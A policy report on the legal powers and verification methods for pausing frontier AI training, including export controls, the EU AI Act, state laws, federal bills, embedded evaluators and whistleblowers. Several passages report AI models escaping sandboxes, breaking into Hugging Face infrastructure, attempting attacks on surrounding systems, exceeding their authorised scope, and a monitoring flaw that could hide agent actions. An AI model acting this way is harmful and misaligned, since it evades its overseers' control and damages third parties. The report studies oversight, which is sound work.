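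The legal argument behind the order is weak, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under a doctrine called "deemed export", a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing its weights, design or source code. Commerce's own export bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

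Commerce could reply that foreigners might copy the model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Review answers that a skilled engineer can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. If that risk doesn't make a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that Congress doubted existing law covered it.

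A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling. A developer facing a longer suspension would have more reason to sue and, on the Review's reading, a good chance of winning.

Even if the courts accepted the theory, it would give Commerce little control over training. A developer doesn't export anything by training a model in Texas with American staff. Commerce could probably control access to the weights themselves, which are the clearest case of a technology, and so keep foreign researchers away from them. That would slow some companies considerably, but Rozenshtein warns that it could remove some of the people needed to fix the problem. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were one in June, because every user had to go through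 them. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would have had no effect on copies that people had already downloaded.

The government also asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed, limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. This report counts that as a voluntary pause because OpenAI could have refused. But after what happened to Anthropic, refusing would have looked risky, so the export power probably influences companies besides the one that received the letter.

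### The European Union can recall a model, but only once it is on the market

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a statute written for ordering a pause. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. It can then evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access through an interface or to the source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

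Under the article, the Commission can ask for mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat that condition, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A company could still challenge a recall in the EU's courts as disproportionate. Although the article uses the word "request", Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't comply.

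The article does not specify how quickly the Commission must act. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers binding commitments during those talks, the Commission can accept them and close the matter. This is a sensible way to deal with a careless company that wants to stay in the European market, but it could take too long if people are already using a model to attack hospitals.

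The largest gap is unreleased models. The European Commission's answers to common questions say the rules apply to providers "placing such models on the market in the Union". Article 3 of the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that trains a dangerous model in California and uses it only to write code for its successor hasn't supplied it to anyone, so the Commission has no model to withdraw from the market.

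There is a partial exception when a company has already released one version of a model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run counts as part of the same model. The Commission could therefore argue that its powers also cover a more capable version that the company refined from the same run and kept in-house. This argument wouldn't apply to a new pretraining run whose results the company never sells, which is the case that matters most for a pause on training.

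The AI Office may still learn of incidents inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The institute contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. Even with the report, however, the Commission could order OpenAI to withdraw a model only if it was on sale.

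### State laws that require reports

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei describes the laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation. He explains that while nobody knew exactly what the risks would look like, developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and legislators could use that evidence to write stricter rules later.

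California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further into companies than the EU's Act because it covers internal deployment. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company fails to meet these duties. No state official can order it to stop training, stop internal use or withdraw a product, which is why Governor Newsom's administration asked for an emergency power in November.

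New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced most of the text with something close to California's law. The final act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026, and Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws.

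Reporting duties make it easier to order a stop later, because officials already receive the company's risk assessments. But the developer still decides whether to stop. A company could truthfully tell California that its new model is dangerous and that it intends to continue anyway, and still comply fully with the reporting rules.

Nothing in these laws clearly allows an official to stop the training run at Kestrel, the fictional developer from the hospital example. The successful test attack hurt nobody, so California might first learn of it from a routine summary. The Commission could do nothing, because Kestrel hasn't placed the model on the market. Commerce could send a letter barring Kestrel's foreign employees from using the weights, but the American staff could still finish the run.

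### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills introduced in 2026 would create powers to stop AI work, but Congress has passed none of them. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would write state-style reporting duties into federal law and add an emergency shutdown authority. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce it. The licensing scheme would apply in full only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. In *AI #179 Part 2*, a first impression written before studying the full text, thezvi saw a danger in concentrating enforcement in this office. Because the bill would permanently override state laws in the same field, nobody else could act if the under secretary had no interest in enforcing it or the office wasn't yet running,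 which could leave the country with less enforcement than before.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is much narrower and does not cover training. It would require covered companies to be able to shut down inference or customer access on request or in a crisis. An order to stop is useless if the company can't carry it out quickly. According to thezvi, the maximum fine is about $20 million a day, and a court injunction would matter more than the money. He also notes that coverage depends on the revenue a model has already earned, so a new model is exempt on its release day, which may be its most dangerous. Models with published weights are always exempt, since nobody can switch off other people's copies.

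The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people intellectually. It would also halt work on advanced AI until the country had comprehensive federal rules, according to Common Dreams. This is the only pause in these bills that would start without a regulator first finding a danger in a particular model. Officials would not need to measure capability to start it, but they would still need to decide which development counts as advanced. The pause, which its sponsors call temporary, would end when the regulations were ready, so it could last for years if Congress couldn't agree on them.

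### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November would give a public authority power over the activity that existing law leaves alone. It is an outline for legislation with no bill attached. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles, which would apply to companies that develop AI at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it in-house and when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
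2. A government agency, or a third party that the government authorises, tests the models and audits the companies. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, its training or its internal use, following a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to that of an employee.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
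5. If a model reaches a set level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

The plan contains two grounds for stopping a model. Under the testing principle, officials would have to judge that the risk was unacceptable, which a company could dispute for months. Under the capability standards, they would need to show only that the model had reached a stated level and that the company lacked the required safeguards. That is easier to prove, as long as someone has already written down the levels and standards. In Kestrel's case, an agency with either power could stop the training run and the in-house use as well as the release.

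The November plan is considerably stronger than Amodei's June proposal, and adds training and internal use to what the authorities could block. In June he asked for a power to "block or deter deployment", limited to four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the Fable order came within days. Anthropic's accompanying framework covered developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also pass a financial test, such as $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

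Mandatory testing can achieve very little if the agency responsible for it can't block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but couldn't stop the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so companies would benefit when the agency had too few staff. A law could reverse this incentive by keeping each model off the market until its evaluation was finished. Every delay at the agency would then cost the developer money, which would give companies good reason to complain if the agency was underfunded.

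Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the regulations. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that the tests and audits would have real consequences. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, are more critical. According to Common Dreams, they argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, and that companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection applies most strongly to the testing principle, which relies on such judgements, and less to a rule that stops work whenever a company can't show that it has the required safeguards.

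Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Under that rule, officials probably could not have stopped Kestrel's training run, because the catastrophe would still have been months away. Amodei says he will make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to the first serious bill based on them will show whether it supports the power to block training when that power could apply to Anthropic.

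### What makes a drug trial or an aircraft easier to stop

Amodei's model for this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and he also compares AI with drugs. American aviation and drug regulators stop companies fairly often, and the companies nearly always obey.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days. The FDA can then impose a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one that is under way. Section 312.42 of its regulations lists the grounds, including an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the participants. The FDA can also impose a hold if the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk, so it doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. It can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. The trial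 can go ahead only when the FDA agrees, and the agency has 30 days to reply after the company has answered every point.

AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine trials show the difference between such a hold and a company's own pause. The company stopped them worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a British volunteer fell ill. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA did not allow the American trial to resume until 23 October.

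The FAA can act even faster. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that type. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure, and airlines could return each aircraft to service once it had passed. The grounding lasted 18 days, the same as the controls on Fable. But the FAA was using a settled power, it published its order, and airlines knew which inspection each aircraft had to pass. Anthropic received a private letter based on a disputed reading of export law and had to negotiate to get the controls lifted.

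Both agencies can stop an activity just by suspending permission they have already given, because a company may not give an experimental drug to people, or fly passengers in an aircraft, without that permission. An AI developer needs no permission to start a training run, so a regulator who wants to stop one must first find a legal power to do so and then prove that it applies. Licensing frontier training would let a regulator stop a run by suspending the licence, and would also require the developer to tell the regulator about the run before it began.

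Outsiders also help both agencies notice a breach. Doctors run drug trials in hospitals, overseen by independent ethics boards, and the company has seven days to report an unexpected death that the drug may have caused. A grounded aircraft that takes off appears on radar. Each flight is a separate violation under section 39.9 of the aviation regulations, and pilots risk their own licences. A training run involves far fewer people, nearly all of whom work for the developer or its data centre.

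Drug companies and airlines have strong reasons to obey their regulators. A drug company that ignored a hold would spoil its chances of selling the drug, because it needs the same agency's approval to do so. An airline needs the FAA's certificate to fly. An AI company that plans to keep its model in-house needs nothing further from a regulator, so a regulator can't pressure it by threatening to refuse a later approval.

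Neither power goes as far as a pause on AI training would. A clinical hold stops a company from giving a drug to people but lets its chemists keep improving it. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX fleet in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, Boeing kept building the aircraft for about ten months and parked them. The danger in those cases began when someone took the drug or boarded the aircraft, so the regulators could leave research and production alone. A dangerous AI model can do harm before its release, as Hugging Face learned in July. An authority with only the FDA's or the FAA's kind of power would have had no control over the test in which that harm occurred.

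## Can outsiders tell whether a company has paused?

No authority had clear power to halt training in 2026, so that year's training pauses were voluntary and the companies didn't have to prove them. These pauses are still the best evidence of what outsiders can learn about a stopped training run. In each case below, the developer decided when to stop and kept control over when to resume, and most of what the public knows comes from the developer.

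| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An agent incident in July and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Nothing beyond OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Security tests using AI agents | 11 days | Nothing beyond OpenAI's account |
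| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The release planned for October | Not disclosed | Open-ended | Whether a model of that name is on sale |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to demand better security and alignment first | Pretraining of the next flagship model | Smaller research runs and product releases | At least six weeks | A brief statement in the company's prospectus |

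### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first halted runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

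An inspector checking whether OpenAI had stopped training might have found training under way during those two weeks, even though the company's statement was true. To check the pause, the inspector would have needed a list of the training runs it covered and the date each could restart, but OpenAI's announcement of 18 August doesn't include either.

In the broader September pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement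 learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, training had been running again for 22 days, twice the length of the pause. A company can end a voluntary pause this way without breaking any rule. In an external pause, a regulator could prevent unannounced restarts by requiring notice beforehand, which would be almost no burden for an honest company.

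On 30 November OpenAI said the September pause had "a real competitive cost", which is some evidence that it really did stop. It also complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Its rivals don't know whether OpenAI follows them either, and even a company that pauses honestly gets little credit from competitors who can't check.

A halted release is easier to observe, because anyone can see whether a product is on sale. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But outsiders cannot tell from a halted release whether training or internal use has stopped, and a company could release a nearly identical model under another name.

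### What OpenAI's own rules required for Astra

OpenAI had a written rule for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

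OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. By 18 August, some Astra training and tests met those controls and could proceed, but OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of other workloads.

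OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios also reported this restriction in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement (OpenAI, *Safety overview*).

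OpenAI thus announced the dangerous capability and the adequacy of its safeguards together, so the public never saw a period in which the duty to halt applied. One can read this as caution, since the company had begun restricting work 25 days before it confirmed the rating. Its decision was also supported by simulations based on the July incident, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while OpenAI recorded no such attempts by Astra. On a less favourable reading, OpenAI kept developing a model that it suspected was Critical, and confirmed the rating only when it was ready to release the model.

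Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these readings, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged whether it had met the standard. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes recommendations that senior leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework was also out of date. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still rewriting the document, which mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

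A regulator using the same threshold would need to require developers to stop as soon as they can't rule out the capability, since confirming it may take weeks. It would also need someone other than the developer to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard, preferably before the model reaches the threshold.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its delayed training run

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition is hard to check because the size of a lead depends on unreleased models at several companies, so even Anthropic can only estimate it.

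OpenAI has a narrower escape clause. It may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival and acknowledge the change publicly, which at least gives outsiders an announcement to look for.

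Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards, not to an incident. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow. Both companies' written policies were poor guides to what they did, since Anthropic paused without a firm promise to do so and OpenAI applied a partial halt after promising a full one.

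Tech Trenches, a technology blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see when pretraining begins. A company could have planned all along to start in January, then invented an earlier date and announced a delay. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

The best reply comes from the same blogger, who points to the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before listing its shares. It disclosed that the company had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". He believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is substantial, since section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue the company over a material misstatement in the registration documents without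 proving that it intended to deceive them.

But the prospectus is much better evidence that Anthropic decided to delay than that it kept to the decision. "More than a month" gives no start date, and Anthropic could have changed its mind after the filing. Securities law also protects investors against losses, so the people with most reason to care about a broken pause might have no claim. If Anthropic had secretly begun pretraining in November, shareholders would have found it hard to show that the secret had cost them money, and some might have welcomed the news.

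### What an embedded evaluator could see

Amodei wants independent evaluators embedded in every frontier company, which could answer the blogger's objection. The Indian Express reported that in his September plan he promised them desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk-assessment teams. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product.

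Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models is not enough. Evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, but testing that version could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. But the argument is even stronger for a pause, because a company that claims to have stopped training has no new finished model to test.

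Suppose Kestrel, the fictional developer, is under an order to stop training and has 60,000 chips, which provide 43.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Kestrel declares 24 million for customers, 6 million for safety research and 8 million for permitted small experiments. An evaluator who could read the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, would find 5.2 million chip-hours unexplained, enough to keep about 7,200 chips busy all month. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those chip-hours could supply about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A pretraining run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 21 months at that pace, so Kestrel could conceal some harmful work but not a large new run.

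Relabelling is harder to detect because the totals add up. Kestrel might record a training run as customer traffic. The evaluator could compare the scheduler's records with customer bills and check whether the job saved new versions of the weights, which training does and serving customers does not. Reinforcement learning is easier to disguise than pretraining because the model spends much of the run generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference. The evaluator may have to read the code to tell the two apart.

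A label can also be partly true. Work that Kestrel calls safety research might make its next model more capable, and a "small experiment" might be the first part of the forbidden run. The evaluator couldn't settle these cases from computing logs alone, and would also need to read planning documents, interview staff privately and follow what Kestrel later does with the weights. A regulator could limit the size of any permitted run so that fewer decisions depend on what the company intended.

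METR's work at Anthropic shows that this kind of access can reveal unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute, from 12 August to 29 October. Their report disclosed three unreleased models whose training runs had finished in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also mentioned an unreleased model from 2022. An outsider counting product launches would not have known how many models Anthropic had trained.

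The review doesn't confirm the November delay, because it ended before the postponed run was due to start. Anthropic also gave METR model codenames that differed from its internal ones. That is reasonable in a published report, but an evaluator checking a pause would need the internal names to find the matching jobs in the company's records.

### What access the companies have granted

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. The lack of access to architecture matters for a pause because an evaluator could count the chip-hours used in a supposedly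 small experiment but not tell whether it used the design of the postponed flagship model.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators answer narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

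OpenAI began with a smaller trial, for which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices they could not take away. The researchers saw internal code and documents and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

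The evaluators' stay probably overlapped with OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which took place between the July incident and 18 August. But they were there to examine the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and on-site evaluators can't vouch for a pause unless checking it is part of their job.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He made a similar complaint about both OpenAI and Anthropic after Amodei's November essay. He thinks the companies are doing something useful, but that protecting intellectual property has proved expensive and annoying enough to weaken the original promise.

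### Trade secrets, independence and staffing

A company may want to hide the information that an evaluator most needs to publish. Sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said the negotiations became tense in October, when Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies still insisted on protecting confidential information.

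METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show rivals how to move faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

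McCandlish's reason is serious, because publishing methods that accelerate research could undermine the slowdown that the evaluators are meant to support. But it applies less to checking a pause. An evaluator could certify, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models, that no training run above a stated size took place between two dates. Anthropic has already announced the two months itself. A signed statement on this narrow question would be more useful to the public than a long report that omits the main evidence.

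It is harder to ensure that evaluators are independent when companies choose their own. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR took no payment for its eleven-week review, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

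That review used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews. This was roughly half a year's work for one person, to examine a company training several frontier models at once. The companies and evaluators have also discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but every company would then need its own team. At six evaluators each, five companies would need 30 people, whom the companies also want to hire for their skills.

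Even a well-staffed team of outside evaluators can't stop a training run. If METR found that Anthropic had secretly started pretraining, it could report this publicly, because Anthropic has agreed not to veto findings about its practices. But Anthropic could still continue training. Evaluators could enforce an external pause only if they had a duty to report a breach to a regulator and the regulator had the power to act.

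### How resident inspectors work in nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each site. Section 50.70 of its regulations requires the operator to provide office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC normally moves resident inspectors after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the people they oversee. A plant operator would break the law by withdrawing this access, whereas an AI company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

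The inspectors also work for an agency that can order a plant to shut down. In March 1987 the NRC did this at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. Its reactors stayed off for about two years. Peach Bottom had resident inspectors, but the case began with a tip, so permanent access didn't guarantee that inspectors would notice misconduct, even in the control room.

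Amodei prefers the comparison with banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left relevant figures out of its regular reports and that the OCC had failed to follow up. METR has about a tenth as many people at Anthropic. A team that small could easily miss a run in a data centre it never visits, especially if it relies on the company's own summaries.

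Banking law also offers a way to handle trade secrets. Examiners can see a bank's confidential records, but federal law makes it a crime for them to reveal the names of its borrowers without permission. The public learns little from an ordinary examination and relies on the agency to act on the findings. AI evaluators now publish their findings partly because no regulator has the power to act on them. An official inspector could disclose less than these evaluators do and still be more useful in enforcing a pause.

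Both agencies get most of their money from the industries they regulate, so company funding doesn't by itself rule out independence. The law requires banks and plant operators to pay, and they can't choose their examiner or cancel the fee after a critical report. A levy on frontier developers could fund evaluators in the same way, with a public body assigning them to companies.

### Whistleblowers

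Employees may know about a hidden run before an evaluator finds it. Engineers schedule the jobs, repair failed chips and watch the results throughout a pretraining run. To keep a run secret, a company would have to mislead many of them or persuade them to stay quiet. Whistleblower protections therefore make concealment riskier, even if nobody comes forward.

California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. This covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only schedules training jobs might not be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

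Ending a voluntary pause early may not violate any law, but a false statement about the pause might. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company claimed to have stopped training for safety reasons while the run continued, an employee could report the false claim.

Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, securities law gives its staff another way to report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee with proof that Anthropic invented its original November date could report a misleading prospectus. To help enforce an external pause,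 legislators could offer similar rewards for evidence of forbidden training and extend protection to contractors and data-centre staff.

Internal reporting channels are weaker. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lets employees report suspected violations and request summaries of test results, with limits for highly sensitive information, but the company investigates itself. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their vested shares at risk if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news coverage. A regulator would need a channel outside the company and a ban on contracts that discourage people from using it. It would also need insiders who understand what they are seeing, and there may be fewer of them as AI agents run more of the experiments.

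## What happens to human oversight when AI systems do the development work?

An engineer can report a forbidden training run only if she recognises it as one. She learns to do so by working on the company's models, and AI agents now do some of that work. If this continues, an external pause could become hardest to enforce in the situation where a government most wants one. The argument has four steps:

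1. People who understand how a company develops its models carry out a pause order and check that others obey it.
2. As AI systems do more of the development, people follow less of it.
3. The capability that most warrants a pause is the ability to automate AI development, because it speeds up the arrival of every other danger.
4. So human oversight may be weakest when a model reaches the threshold.

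The last step follows if the first three are true, but each is only partly true. The second has the most evidence, and most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

### How much of the work AI systems do

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, meaning code accepted into the shared version that the whole company uses. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do or how carefully anyone read it. It would also rise if Claude wrote longer programs than a person would.

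Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, as Tech Trenches notes. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings behind these estimates.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to intervene, so someone was following those tasks closely enough to help. OpenAI's next target is a fully automated researcher by March 2028, a date Altman set last year, according to Fist and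 Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic is the best outside evidence. METR concluded, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Bot Mutiny gives METR's guess for AI's share as about 80 per cent, which would put Anthropic's pace without AI's help at about 1.2 times the old one.

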